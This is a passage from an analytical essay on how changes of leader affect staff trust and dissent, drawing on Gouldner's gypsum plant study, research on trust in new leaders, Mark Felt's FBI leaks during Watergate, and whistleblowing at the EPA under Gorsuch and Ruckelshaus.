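- Grievances and broken promises had accumulated, and Landman's arrival brought the resulting distrust to a head.
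- The new machines were faster than the old equipment at the end of the line, where workers had to take the boards off, and the speed-up made them anxious.
- Foremen were doing production work themselves, which the men regarded as a way of watching them.

Only the third directly concerns a change of manager, and it is the case's best evidence that repeated turnover is itself harmful. When a manager leaves, workers can't hold him to his promises, and his successor may not know about them or feel bound by them. Peele's short tenure could therefore have damaged trust even if Landman had been the more sympathetic manager.

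The strike ended in a compromise that expanded the plant's bureaucratic procedures. It did not restore the indulgency pattern, and many of the tensions remained. This was not a complete defeat for workers, because formal rules also restrict managers. The plant's bidding rules, for example, let a man with an aggressive supervisor apply for a vacant job elsewhere. Workers who can no longer rely on a manager's goodwill have more reason to want such protections in writing.

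### Did the succession cause the strike?

Gouldner thought the succession was one of several causes. In his explanation, the market became harder after the war and headquarters pushed for efficiency. That push led to the new machinery, a manager with orders to raise output, and the replacement of the old lieutenants. Together these changes produced the close supervision that broke the indulgency pattern.

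Burawoy argues that Gouldner still gave too much weight to the succession. The company had begun installing the machinery before Old Doug died, and Burawoy thinks the machines alone would have taken control of the pace of work away from the men and undermined the old leniency. Competition had increased, and higher unemployment had weakened the workers' position. If Old Doug had lived, he might have had to introduce strict rules himself.

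The plant's history supports Burawoy's case. It had six successions in 24 years, but only Peele's threatened the indulgency pattern. Burawoy takes this number from Gouldner's book and assumes that the plant had not gone through an earlier strict period. The average is one succession every four years, so Old Doug may have been in charge for less time than the summary suggests when it describes a management team in place "for many years", although an average can hide one long tenure. The understanding between managers and workers had therefore survived fairly frequent turnover. Peele's succession probably differed because of the task headquarters gave him and the conditions in which he had to carry it out.

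Old Doug's death can help show what happens when a leader disappears because, unlike a dismissal, it was not part of a plan to change the plant. But headquarters chose his successor, Peele, to raise production, so the case can't separate the effect of a new manager from the effect of a new mission.

Management had alternatives, which supports Gouldner's explanation. It could have tried to improve morale by setting machine speeds jointly with the workers, but it rejected this because it believed it had the right to make such decisions alone. Market pressure explains why the company wanted more output, but not fully why it used punishment to get it. A manager with Old Doug's ties might have introduced the same machines with less conflict.

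Burawoy also suggests that management may have condoned the strike in order to change how the plant was run. This is speculation, and his article offers no evidence that management intended this. He did no fieldwork at the plant and was reinterpreting Gouldner's evidence from a Marxist position, in which conflict between owners and workers is expected. The dates and the earlier successions are stronger parts of his argument.

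Most plausibly, headquarters' drive for output was the main cause of the conflict and the succession made it worse. Peele lacked the relationships that might have softened the change, and Landman inherited promises that others had broken. One plant cannot show how much each of these contributed or how often a strict successor leads to a strike.

### Feelings about the old leader and trust in the new one

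Old Doug's workers had reason to miss him, but staff may feel very differently about a manager who bullied them. Ballinger and Schoorman (2007) built a model around this difference in *Individual reactions to leadership succession in workgroups*. Schoorman had also developed, with two colleagues, the model of trust based on ability, benevolence and integrity.

Their model starts with how good each employee's relationship with the departing leader was. That relationship influences how the employee feels about the departure, and the feeling influences how much the employee initially trusts the new leader. It also affects how the employee communicates about work, how motivated and satisfied they are, and whether they leave. Two people in the same office can therefore trust a new boss to different degrees before that boss has done anything.

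Ballinger, Schoorman and Lehman (2009), in *Will you trust your new boss?*, studied employees of veterinary hospitals whose leaders had changed. When an employee had no history with the new leader, feelings about the old leader's departure predicted trust in the new one. When the employee and the new leader had already worked together, the employee's opinion of the leader's ability in the previous job predicted trust beyond what those feelings predicted. The researchers found the same relationships between feelings and trust in a simulation that followed student groups over time.

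Ballinger's doctoral dissertation, *The impact of leadership succession on individuals in work groups*, reports four studies. In one part, researchers interviewed employees of 11 veterinary hospitals within three months of a change of leader. Those who felt positive about the change tended to rate the new leader's ability and benevolence higher. Another study matched a survey at 13 hospitals to existing records of employees' attitudes and departures.

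These results imply that replacing a disliked leader can raise trust. An employee who is relieved to see a director go is likely to trust the next one more at first than an employee who is grieving, even if both know equally little about the newcomer. The effect of turnover on trust would then depend on who leaves as well as on who arrives.

Some employees in the hospital interviews may have given favourable answers about both the change and the new boss because they were in a better mood or more trusting by nature. The student simulation helps with this problem because it followed people over time, but students in a temporary group have much less at stake than employees whose jobs depend on the new leader. Neither the interviews nor the simulation tested whether distrust led to leaks or protests.

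Peele fits the model fairly well. Headquarters sent him in, so the workers probably had no experience of him to weigh against their feelings about Old Doug. An insider whose competence they respected might have started with more trust. But the model is about first impressions, and Peele soon gave the workers better reasons to distrust him. Later impressions matter for performance too. Dirks, Sweeney and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the change and development of trust and the implications for new leaders*, found that the performance of new leaders and their units depended on whether trust was rising or falling, as well as on its level.

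#### The loyal may leave first

Employees who were close to the old leader are also more likely to leave, as Ballinger's dissertation found in the hospitals' records. *Leader-member exchange and turnover before and after succession events* (Ballinger, Lehman and Schoorman, 2010) studied the reasons in a simulated succession. People who had a good relationship with the old leader reacted differently to the change, and those reactions explained the link between the relationship and their intention to leave.

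Such departures can make a survey of staff trust misleading. Suppose an office has ten employees. Four were close to the old director and rate their trust in the new one at 2 out of 10, while the other six rate it at 6. The average is (4 × 2 + 6 × 6)/10 = 4.4. If three of the four loyal employees resign, the average rises to (2 + 6 × 6)/7 ≈ 5.4, even though nobody trusts the director more than before.

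The three who left also know the institution well, dislike its new direction, and no longer depend on it for a salary. If any of them later spoke to a reporter, the leak would come from people the staff survey no longer covered. This is an inference, since Ballinger and colleagues measured departures and intentions to leave but not what people did afterwards.

#### From work groups to public bodies

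The hospital studies examined leaders of work groups, whom employees usually deal with directly. Lipponen (2020) notes that research on succession has concentrated on chief executives and that lower-level leaders are usually closer to employees, psychologically and physically. Employees may therefore feel more strongly about a departing supervisor than about an agency head whom most of them rarely meet. But Taylor's Australian surveys linked internal reporting most closely to trust in senior managers, so a distant leader can still affect whether people speak up.

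Evidence on public bodies is thinner. Zuzana Murdoch, who studies public administration at the University of Bergen, and her co-authors note that public organisations change their top leaders regularly, but that researchers know little about how these changes affect staff attitudes. Li, Hausknecht and Dragoni (2020) describe a similar gap. Researchers had studied how individuals react when their supervisor leaves, but had done little to connect changes of mid-level leaders with departures across a whole unit.

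### Changing the founders' model

Research on young technology firms comes closer to separating the effects of a new leader from those of a new way of running the organisation. In a 2001 study of high-technology start-ups in Silicon Valley, the sociologists James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton examined each firm's employment model, meaning its leaders' ideas about what should attach people to the firm, whom to hire, and how to coordinate and control their work. For example, one founder might rely on close ties and a shared culture, and another on challenging projects or formal procedures.

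Baron, Hannan and Burton found that more employees left when firms changed these models, and that the departures harmed later performance. The increase in departures appeared to be concentrated among the longest-serving employees, which they interpreted as disenchantment among the old guard. These employees had joined under one set of expectations and now worked under another, much like Gouldner's workers after Peele arrived. But the engineers could probably find new jobs more easily than gypsum workers in a rural town with rising unemployment, so they had less reason to stay and fight.

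A founder can change the model without leaving, and a new chief executive can keep it, so the effects of the two changes can be studied separately. If the model matters more, departures should rise in firms where the founder stays but abandons the original model, and stay roughly level where an outsider takes over and preserves it. If the person matters more, the results should be reversed. The two effects can't be separated in firms that change both at once, as the gypsum plant did when Peele replaced Old Doug.

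## Leaks from the FBI after Hoover's death, 1972–73

The FBI lost its director much as the gypsum plant lost Old Doug. J. Edgar Hoover died in office in May 1972, and President Richard Nixon replaced him with an outsider who had orders to change the Bureau. The best-known protest that followed was by one man, Mark Felt, the FBI's second-ranking official. He secretly helped Bob Woodward of the Washington Post report on Watergate, the scandal over a burglary and its cover-up that forced Nixon to resign in 1974. The public knew Felt only as "Deep Throat" until he identified himself in 2005.

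### Fourteen months without a permanent director

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Night of 1–2 May 1972 | Hoover dies |
| 3 May 1972 | Nixon makes L. Patrick Gray acting director |
| 17 June 1972 | Police arrest five burglars at the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate complex |
| 19 June 1972 | Felt gives Woodward his first known help on the burglary |
| 19 October 1972 | Nixon learns that Felt is leaking |
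| 21 February 1973 | Nixon nominates Gray as permanent director |
| 17 April 1973 | Nixon formally withdraws the nomination |
| 27 April 1973 | Gray resigns |
| 30 April 1973 | William Ruckelshaus becomes acting director |
| Late June 1973 | Felt has left the FBI |
| 9 July 1973 | Ruckelshaus hands over to Clarence Kelley |

Hoover had led the Bureau for almost 48 years, so hardly anyone there had worked under another director. Gray was a Justice Department lawyer with little police experience. He was acting head for more than nine months before Nixon nominated him, and during that time he had to investigate Nixon's staff while Nixon decided whether he would keep the job.

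At the Senate hearings, senators questioned Gray's independence from the White House and his handling of the Watergate investigation, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). When Nixon announced that he would withdraw the nomination, he asked Gray to stay on as acting director until the Senate confirmed someone else (Nixon, 1973, *Statement About Intention To Withdraw the Nomination of L. Patrick Gray III*), but Gray soon resigned. Ruckelshaus, the first head of the Environmental Protection Agency, filled in for ten weeks, according to the FBI's *William Doyle Ruckelshaus*. Kelley, the police chief of Kansas City, had spent 21 years in the FBI.

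### The conflict before Hoover's death

In *Deep Throat, Watergate, and the Bureaucratic Politics of the FBI*, the historian Beverly Gage (2012) argues that the leaks grew out of a conflict between the White House and the FBI that began well before Gray arrived. In her account, Nixon believed that elected politicians should control federal agencies. Hoover had spent his career keeping politicians away from the FBI, though he was happy to do them favours.

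In June 1970 the White House proposed the Huston Plan, which would have expanded the opening of mail, phone taps and undercover surveillance against the antiwar left. The heads of four other agencies signed a report in favour. Hoover added footnotes objecting to it, including one that called the mail programme "clearly illegal", and said he would carry out the plan only if the president authorised it in writing. The attorney general saw the danger of a written order and advised Nixon to drop the plan, which he did in late July.

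Hoover feared that exposure of spying on radicals would damage the Bureau, though he did not object to the spying in principle. His demand for a written order worked because Nixon did not want to sign one, and it worked again when Nixon tried to ease him into retirement. In 1971 the White House set up its own covert team, the "Plumbers", to do jobs that Hoover would not. Members of the team organized the Watergate burglary.

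While Hoover was alive, senior FBI officials who resented White House pressure had a director who could resist it from within. Gray's instructions were to ensure the Bureau's "complete loyalty to the Administration", according to a White House memo that Gage quotes. On a tape described by the National Security Archive (2005), a research centre that publishes declassified documents, Nixon told Gray on 4 May that a "house cleaning" would come later, when it would attract less attention.

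Felt had expected to get the job. Hoover had promoted him to the third-ranking post in July 1971, and the man between them was in poor health. In his 1979 memoir, Felt wrote that it had never occurred to him that Nixon would appoint an outsider. He regarded Gray as a political hack and disliked his reforms, which included admitting women as agents and relaxing the dress code. But he hid this well. After Gray's first meeting with senior officials, Felt phoned to tell him he had done a "magnificent job".

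### Felt's official routes

Felt ran the Watergate investigation day to day, so he had considerable power to protect it without talking to anyone outside the FBI. At a meeting on 21 June 1972, he, Gray and others agreed that the investigation must be impartial and thorough because the FBI's reputation was at stake, according to a memo summarised in the National Security Archive's *The Deep Throat File* (2005). If Felt was worried about interference, he could have told Gray first.

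Gray soon proved to be the wrong person to tell, because he let White House officials sit in on FBI interviews and, as he later disclosed at his confirmation hearings, gave reports from the investigation to John Dean, the White House counsel. Dean was working for the people under suspicion, so they could learn from the files what witnesses had said and where the investigation was heading. An employee of Nixon's re-election committee later alleged that Dean had passed her confidential FBI interviews to the committee. Dean denied this in a conversation with Nixon on 20 March 1973, according to the Nixon Presidential Library's transcript.

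At Dean's request, Gray also burned files on political espionage. Felt probably could not have cited this as a reason for leaking in 1972, because Gray kept it secret. As late as 16 April 1973, Gray was telling Henry Petersen, head of the Justice Department's criminal division, that he had never received the papers, as Nixon remarks in the Nixon Presidential Library's *Transcript of a Recording of a Meeting*.

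Gray reported to Attorney General Richard Kleindienst, a Nixon appointee. Time reported that when Kleindienst recommended Gray to the Senate, he praised Gray's loyalty to Nixon, among other qualities. The prosecutors also worked in Kleindienst's department. The April tape shows that Petersen was by then telling Nixon what he had learned, so a complaint to the prosecutors might well have reached the White House. But Kleindienst was not hostile to Felt, and proposed him as acting director on the day Gray resigned. Nixon refused, saying he wanted someone who was "not part of the old guard".

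Congress was independent of the president, but the Senate did not vote to set up its Watergate committee until early February 1973, according to Time's *WATERGATE*. Before then, Felt would have had to find a sympathetic member of Congress and trust that person to keep his name secret. FBI officials had been leaking to friendly members since the 1940s, on condition that they hid the source, according to an essay published by History News Network. Nixon had been one of the recipients.

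By March 1973 the Senate had become a more realistic option. According to a transcript from the Nixon Presidential Library, Gray offered to let senators see FBI material and to send agents to brief them, and Nixon told Dean that Gray must be out of his mind. Felt could have tried to testify at Gray's hearings, but he would have been publicly opposing his own director for a job he wanted, with little legal protection. The Whistleblower Protection Act was 16 years away, and the Justice Department had no inspector general.

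Leaking was also unusually safe for Felt, because he oversaw the search for the leaker. In September 1972, after FBI information appeared in the Post, he had the head of the Washington field office "forcibly remind" agents to be careful about discussing the case. On 21 February 1973, the day Nixon nominated Gray, Felt wrote a memo asking for an analysis of which parts of a Post story could have come from the FBI and who had access to them. He also wrote in the memo that the paper's coverage contained "much fiction and half truths".

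Felt also kept his job when the White House identified him. On 19 October 1972 H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, told the president that a confidential source had named Felt. Haldeman warned that Felt would "unload everything" if they moved against him, according to the transcript in CBS News' *Did Nixon Know Deep Throat's ID?*. Few insiders know enough to deter retaliation in this way. In the terms of the earlier worked example, leaking was likely to succeed and to do Felt little harm, so even a modest loss of confidence in the official routes could have made it his best choice.

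### Protecting the Bureau or winning the directorship

Felt and Woodward both presented the leaks as a defence of the FBI against political control. In a speech in October 1973, Felt complained of too much White House interference. In his memoir, he described Watergate as an assault on government institutions and on the FBI's integrity. Woodward wrote in 2005 that Felt never expressed much outrage about the crimes and used Watergate to reassert the Bureau's independence. Gage agrees, and thinks Felt was protecting Hoover's legacy more than the Constitution.

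Max Holland rejects this in his 2012 book *Leak: Why Mark Felt Became Deep Throat*. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Leak*, he argues that Felt acted mainly from self-interest and wanted to discredit Gray, whose post Felt had expected to inherit. Holland also points out that Felt had himself authorised illegal entries into homes connected with the Weather Underground, a radical group. Bowman (2013), a former FBI lawyer who reviewed the book, finds Holland's case against the other explanations credible. Dean also praises the book in Justia Verdict's *Getting Watergate's History Right* (2012), but he received Gray's files and so has an obvious interest in an account that makes the leaker look selfish.

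The illegal entries are evidence against the idea that Felt was defending civil liberties. They are little help in judging whether he was defending the FBI, since Hoover's men could approve of break-ins and still object to the White House directing them.

Felt's admission that he expected to be director also supports Holland's case, as does a change in Woodward's account. According to a History News Network review of *Leak*, by 2010 Woodward counted disappointment over the directorship among Felt's reasons for leaking, along with his knowledge of the cover-up and his distrust of Gray. Haldeman had similarly told Nixon in 1972 that Felt wanted "to be in the top spot".

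The dates also count against Felt's explanation. On 19 June 1972 he confirmed to Woodward that E. Howard Hunt, who worked at the White House, was probably involved in the burglary. A tape published by the Los Angeles Times (1990) shows that four days later Nixon approved a plan to have the CIA tell the FBI to drop the investigation. Felt's first tip therefore came before the interference that would best justify it. He may have expected interference, given what he thought of Gray, but he had not yet seen much of it.

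Felt had also helped Woodward before the burglary. Gage reports that Felt gave Woodward information about the shooting of the presidential candidate George Wallace in May 1972 and about the ITT Corporation, which the FBI had investigated early that year over alleged bribes to Nixon's staff. If the ITT tips date from that investigation, Felt was leaking while Hoover was still alive. In that case, Gray's appointment may have given Felt a stronger reason to use a contact he already had.

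Ambition does not fully explain why Felt leaked. Only Nixon could make Felt director, yet Felt was helping a newspaper investigate Nixon's staff. Nixon saw this problem at once, calling it "a hell of a way for him to get to the top". Haldeman suggested that Felt might be counting on the Democrat, George McGovern, to win the November election and remove Gray. But Felt kept leaking after McGovern lost.

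Holland can answer that Felt meant to hurt only Gray. The Wilson Center's *Leak*, which summarises a talk by Holland, describes Felt's place in history as "inadvertent". That motive fits the leaks that made Gray look unable to control his own agency, but it fits the tip about Hunt less well, since that tip pointed to the White House. According to Woodward, Felt also kept talking to reporters after he left the FBI and urged the Post to look into suspicious gaps in the White House tapes. By then Gray had left and Felt had no chance of becoming director, though he may have wanted revenge on the president who had forced him out.

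None of the main witnesses is fully reliable. Felt explained himself in a memoir but also denied there that he had leaked anything, and by 2005 he was too ill to add much. Woodward had a source and a famous story to protect. White House officials were guessing at Felt's motive. Haldeman (1972), in *H. R. Haldeman Diaries Collection*, recorded on 20 October that it was "hard to calculate" and that the accusation against Felt might even be part of a plot against him.

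Felt's concern for the Bureau's independence and his wish to run it might be easier to tell apart if Nixon had chosen another of Hoover's men in May 1972. Felt would then have had less reason to leak if he cared mainly about independence, but as much as before if he wanted the job. Nixon did not nominate an FBI veteran until he picked Kelley in June 1973, when Felt was about to leave. The evidence supports a mixture of motives, as with many of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample. Felt probably saw little conflict between them, since he would have thought the best way to protect Hoover's FBI was to put one of Hoover's men in charge, preferably himself.

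### Felt and the rest of the staff

A contested succession gives a senior insider a grudge and something to gain from the new leader's failure. Most staff were never going to be director and have no such stake, so a leak after a change of leader is not by itself evidence that most staff have lost trust in the institution. Felt's leaks are poor evidence that even he had lost trust in the FBI, since he seems to have distrusted Gray and the White House but remained devoted to the FBI.

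Other senior officials were also discontented. On 19 May 1972, less than three weeks after Hoover's death, Louis Nichols, a former FBI official who had run security for Nixon's campaign, warned the president that Gray's appointment signaled to the world that Nixon had no confidence in the Bureau's own people. Gage describes a rebellious old guard over whom Gray had little real control. Most of them had risen under Hoover and stood to lose from the promised housecleaning.

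The views of ordinary agents are harder to establish, and Felt was poorly placed to speak for them. He had run the internal inspections, and field agents called his inspectors the "goon squad". They despised the inspectors for enforcing rules on everything from body weight to punctuation. Some agents may have welcomed a director who let them drink coffee where Hoover had forbidden it.

Angelo Lano, an FBI agent who worked on the Watergate case in the Washington field office, met Woodward's colleague Carl Bernstein in October 1972. An FBI memo states that Lano deflected Bernstein's questions and had come only because Bernstein had promised a clue to his source. Lano had good reason to tell his superiors this, but Bernstein did complain about him to one of them afterwards, which lends the account some support.

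Woodward also had sources in the Justice Department, the Nixon campaign and the White House, where the president had not changed. The scandal was producing leaks in places without a succession fight, so some would probably have come from the FBI even under a director Felt respected.

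## Dissent at the US Environmental Protection Agency, 1981–83

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) changed heads three times between 1981 and 1985, and only the first of the three new heads was hostile to its work. This makes it a better comparison than the gypsum plant or the FBI, where each new head came with orders to change the organization, so the effect of the person is hard to separate from that of the orders. President Ronald Reagan appointed Anne Gorsuch in 1981 to cut back the EPA, which enforces the laws on air, water and toxic waste. She resigned in March 1983, and most of the conflict with staff ended under her successor, William Ruckelshaus.

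### Budget cuts and the Superfund dispute

The EPA was ten years old when Reagan took office. It had grown under presidents of both parties, according to EDGI's *EPA Under Siege* (2023), a history by a network of researchers critical of later cuts to the agency. Its staff therefore had little experience with an administrator who wanted to shrink it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 May 1981 | Gorsuch takes office |
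| 1982 | Congress demands records on the Superfund programme and Gorsuch withholds them |
| December 1982 | The House of Representatives cites her for contempt |
| February 1983 | Reagan dismisses Rita Lavelle, who runs Superfund |
| March 1983 | Gorsuch, now Anne Burford after her marriage, resigns |
| 18 May 1983 | Ruckelshaus takes office |
| Early 1985 | Lee Thomas succeeds Ruckelshaus |

Gorsuch, a conservative state legislator from Colorado, thought environmental rules held back economic growth. Marissa Golden (2000), in *What Motivates Bureaucrats?*, reports that the agency's budget fell 23%, from $1.35 billion in President Carter's last year to $1.04 billion in 1983. The White House budget office then asked for another 9% cut for 1984. Gorsuch defended such cuts before Congress, so career staff lacked the ally they would normally have had in a budget fight.

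The loss of staff is harder to establish. SourceWatch's *Anne Gorsuch*, a wiki page, reports a 23% loss, but it also reports that the budget, excluding Superfund, fell by $200 million, much less than the drop in Golden's figures.

About a year into Gorsuch's tenure, Congress accused the EPA of mishandling Superfund, a $1.6 billion fund for cleaning up toxic waste dumps, and asked for the records. She refused on the White House's instructions, according to Newsday's *Neil Gorsuch's mother took heat in Reagan's day as EPA head*. NRDC's *Scott Pruitt, You've Been Warned* recounts that the Justice Department had represented her in the dispute but announced, as the scandal grew, that it could no longer defend her. NRDC is an environmental campaign group, but its account is consistent with Newsday's, in which Gorsuch took the blame for a decision that was partly the White House's.

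A court later convicted Lavelle of perjury and sentenced her to six months in prison. Nearly 20 other EPA officials resigned, according to The Daily Climate's *Profiles in Scourges*.

Most of the turnover at the top therefore came at the end of the conflict. Gorsuch served for almost 22 months. The EPA had no permanent head for about four months before she arrived and two months after she left, which together made up roughly a fifth of the time between Reagan's inauguration and Ruckelshaus's return.

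### Hit lists and the twelfth floor

Gorsuch and the other political appointees saw the career staff as an obstacle to the president's programme. Golden writes that special assistants in Gorsuch's office compiled "hit lists" of employees whose politics they suspected. A 1978 law had weakened the job protection of senior civil servants, so appointees could demote or transfer them to another city. Those who could not move had to resign.

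Staff said that the appointees made decisions "on the twelfth floor", where Gorsuch had her office. One official with 17 years' service never had a meeting with her. In the enforcement office, appointees recorded their opinions of lawyers' performance in a green book and asked candidates for a special team whether they were "tree huggers". A lawyer who missed a compulsory ethics retreat had to write an essay on who the agency's clients were. He answered that they were the public and received a reprimand, because the appointees considered themselves the clients.

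Gorsuch also reorganised enforcement three times in twelve months. One reorganisation abolished the enforcement office and scattered its lawyers and engineers across the agency, and another left two appointees competing for authority over the same staff. One former official estimated that the agency lost at least six months' work to the confusion. For these employees, the reorganisations were much like turnover, because their immediate bosses kept changing while Gorsuch stayed.

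### The whistleblowers and their routes

Three employees below the top ranks fought the appointees openly. Hugh Kaufman objected that the agency was not spending Superfund money properly or quickly enough. William Sanjour was another long-standing internal critic, and Adrian Gross, a scientist in the pesticides office, opposed some of its decisions to register products. All three complained to their superiors first and went outside the agency when they were not satisfied with the answers.

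| What insiders did | Route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kaufman, Sanjour and Gross raised objections with superiors | Internal channel | Superiors could have changed the decisions |
| Kaufman and Gross testified to Congress | External official channel | Congressional committees oversee the agency |
| Kaufman took Superfund documents to committees | External official channel | The committees were investigating the programme |
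| Kaufman gave documents to the New York Times and appeared on the television programme *60 Minutes* | Outside act | No procedure provides for either |
| Sanjour advised local environmental groups and gave them information for lawsuits | Outside act | No procedure provides for it |
| Former officials campaigned with current staff against the cuts | Outside act | They appealed to the public |

Congress was an official recipient of Kaufman's documents, which helped it do its job, although press accounts often describe his dealings with it as leaking. He therefore used both an official route that worked and an unofficial one that brought publicity.

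*Are You Tough Enough?*, a book chapter on the Reagan cuts, describes current and former employees banding together to resist them. William Drayton, an assistant administrator under Carter, was among the former officials who campaigned against the cuts. Former officials were useful because they understood the agency's budget and Gorsuch could not transfer or demote them.

The three whistleblowers faced retaliation for speaking out. According to Golden, Gross lost his position and his access to the data he was questioning, and the agency investigated Kaufman and put him under surveillance. Sanjour ended up in a post with no duties and no staff. Kaufman eventually won an order from the Department of Labor that protected him, but only after the agency had retaliated.

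Kaufman and Sanjour had both already blown the whistle under earlier administrations, so Gorsuch's arrival did not start their whistleblowing, though it may have given them more to object to and a larger audience.

### What senior staff told Golden

Unlike most of his colleagues, Kaufman was famous. Golden interviewed 70 current and former civil servants to find out how career officials in general had responded to Reagan's appointees. Of these, 21 were from the EPA, and the others came from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the Food and Nutrition Service (which runs food aid), and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division. She chose agencies where Reagan wanted large changes, so that resistance would be likely.

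Nearly all the interviewees held senior grades, and each had joined their agency before Reagan took office. Golden chose many of them at random from directories and found others through colleagues' suggestions. Seventy of the 78 people she approached agreed to be interviewed. Most interviews took place in 1990 and 1991 and lasted about an hour.

Golden sorted the responses into exit, voice, loyalty and neglect. She took the first three terms from Hirschman, but used "loyalty" to mean willing compliance with the president's appointees, out of duty or agreement. "Neglect" meant compliance without conviction, as when staff avoid attention and wait for the appointees to leave. "Voice" ranged from arguing with a superior to sabotage.

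| Agency | Exit | Resistance by those who stayed | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway safety | Little | Very little | Compliance |
| Food and nutrition | Little | Very little; appointees and consultants did most of the leaking | Compliance |
| Civil rights | High | Frequent argument before decisions | Argument, then compliance or exit |
| EPA | High in enforcement, limited elsewhere | Little among senior staff; a few open whistleblowers lower down | Compliance |

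Staff in the Civil Rights Division disliked their appointees' policies at least as much as the EPA's staff did. The division's lawyers argued with their superiors and many left, but they regarded leaking as improper. Once the appointees had decided, the lawyers presented the government's case in court as well as they could. Golden attributes the arguing partly to their profession and partly to their shared liberal views. A leadership hostile to an agency's mission can therefore provoke a great deal of dissent, with little of it going outside official channels.

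Only one of Golden's 21 EPA interviewees said he had argued with the appointees, and they gave him a series of lesser jobs. His colleagues did not support him because they did not want the appointees to link them to him. Some officials helped the appointees conceal things. One followed orders to withhold documents from Congress and was publicly reprimanded for it at a hearing.

Many officials complied because they thought elected leaders had a right to set policy. Others feared for their careers, and many thought the trouble was in some other part of the agency. They also disapproved of the whistleblowers, accusing them of seeking publicity and damaging the EPA's reputation. The appointees repeatedly transferred Gross's supervisor, possibly as punishment for Gross's trips to Congress. This gave other supervisors a reason to discourage dissent.

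The silence probably hurt the appointees too. One official blamed the career staff for Lavelle's indictment, saying they should have warned her that she was doing something wrong. He thought they had kept quiet for fear of being dismissed or transferred. An internal warning might have spared the agency a scandal, but the appointees had made it risky for staff to give one.

No source gives the share of EPA staff who dissented outside official channels. The three named whistleblowers were 0.03% of a workforce of about 10,000, but that figure leaves out anonymous leakers and staff who joined the campaign against the cuts. One of the 21 interviewees (about 5%) dissented by arguing, but only inside the agency.

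### O'Leary and covert resistance

The public administration scholar Rosemary O'Leary uses the term "guerrilla government" for public servants who work against their superiors' wishes, stated or unstated. Guerrillas might leak documents, slow down a task they oppose or quietly help an outside group, and their superiors may never notice. Slowing down a task in this way counts as acting outside official channels even if nobody outside the agency learns of it.

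O'Leary managed a staff of 50 at a state environmental agency before becoming an academic, and her cases include the EPA's regional office in Seattle. Golden's interviewees were senior and mostly worked in Washington. Golden accepts O'Leary's reports of guerrilla tactics at the EPA and warns that the compliance she found in her own interviews may not extend to lower ranks or regional offices. She suggests that strongly committed environmentalists tended to leave or miss promotion during the 1970s, so moderates held most senior posts by 1981.

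Golden relied on interviews, and people who secretly obstructed their bosses have reason to deny it, even to a researcher who promises anonymity. She tried to reduce this problem by asking interviewees about their colleagues and by speaking to former staff and outside observers. At least one interviewee was frank enough to admit lying to Congress under oath to protect an appointee. But colleagues cannot report sabotage they did not notice, so her study probably understates covert resistance.

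O'Leary's cases have the opposite bias, because a researcher looking for guerrillas will study offices where they were active. They can show how covert resistance works and what it achieves, but not how common it is. Golden's evidence is the better guide to what most senior officials did, and O'Leary's to what a determined minority can do. At the EPA a minority was enough to affect events, and Golden thinks the agency's whole history in these years might have been different without the first leaks.

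### Ruckelshaus's return

Bogardus and Bravender report in *Inside Bill Ruckelshaus’ FBI file* (2025) that Reagan chose Ruckelshaus, the EPA's first administrator and briefly acting head of the FBI, partly to raise morale. At the swearing-in on 18 May 1983, Reagan asked for an EPA "trusted and respected by all", according to the agency's own publication *Charting a New Course* (1983).

Most of Gorsuch's team was leaving or had left, and the White House let Ruckelshaus choose their replacements. He picked people who knew the agency, several of whom had worked there before. Lee Thomas took over Lavelle's job. Ruckelshaus also told staff to go back to enforcing the law vigorously, and he promoted someone who had been on the hit lists.

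The day after taking office, Ruckelshaus sent all employees a memo about their contacts with outsiders, *Fishbowl Memo* (1983). In it, he repeated his promise to the Senate that the EPA would operate "in a fishbowl" and told officials to deal openly with both environmentalists and the companies they regulated. He later recalled in *Pruitt is turning his back on transparency at the EPA* (Bangor Daily News, 2017) that the agency began to publish his full schedule and that he held regular lunches with reporters.

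These rules reduced the secrecy that one of Golden's interviewees thought had provoked some of the leaks under Gorsuch, but they did not create a complaints channel for staff. Ruckelshaus affected staff more directly by bringing them back into meetings and asking for their views before he made decisions.

The openness still depended heavily on the administrator. According to First Amendment Coalition's *EPA alerts employees to transparency principles*, every administrator from 1983 to 2001 issued a similar memorandum, but Stephen Johnson, who served under George W. Bush, did not. Zeldin continued the practice in March 2026 with *Message to EPA Employees from Administrator Zeldin*. Staff therefore have to find out from each new administrator whether the promise still holds.

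Golden's interviews are the main evidence that trust recovered. In 21 conversations she heard only one criticism of Ruckelshaus, from someone who liked him overall. Officials said they could speak frankly again, and those who left in the following years did so for personal reasons, such as higher pay. One former official rated relations between appointees and career staff at 1 out of 10 under Gorsuch, 8 under Ruckelshaus and 8.5 under Thomas.

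The interviewees were recalling these events several years later, and almost anyone might have looked good after Gorsuch. They were also senior people who worked closely with Ruckelshaus, so they can't speak for the whole workforce. But their accounts agree closely and describe changes in behaviour, such as the return of open argument, as well as in mood.

Ruckelshaus also started with advantages that few successors have. Many officials already knew his work, and he had a reputation for integrity because he had left the Justice Department in 1973 rather than carry out Nixon's order to fire the Watergate prosecutor. Relief at the old leader's departure probably helped him too, as in the veterinary hospitals. When Gorsuch announced her resignation, EPA staff bought all the champagne in a nearby shop.

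### Turnover or a hostile leadership

Gorsuch's hostility to the EPA's work and staff, rather than turnover itself, damaged trust at the agency. The EPA had changed heads in 1973 and 1977 without comparable conflict. By early 1985 it had its third permanent head in less than four years, after only three in the whole of the 1970s. Yet senior staff cooperated with Ruckelshaus and Thomas more willingly than they had with Gorsuch, and they no longer feared speaking up.

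Thomas's appointment is fairly weak evidence about the effects of turnover. He came from Ruckelshaus's own team and kept to the same course, so staff had little to fear. The EPA's experience suggests that frequent changes of leader do limited harm when policies and the treatment of staff stay much the same, but it is not evidence of what happens when several hostile or unfamiliar heads follow one another.

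Staff actions outside official channels also helped cause turnover. Kaufman's disclosures prompted congressional investigations that led to the departures of Lavelle and Gorsuch, although Gorsuch's refusal to hand over documents was also a major cause. Staff complaints had begun well before the resignations and leaks of early 1983, so anyone who counted only those events might wrongly conclude that unstable leadership had driven staff to the press.

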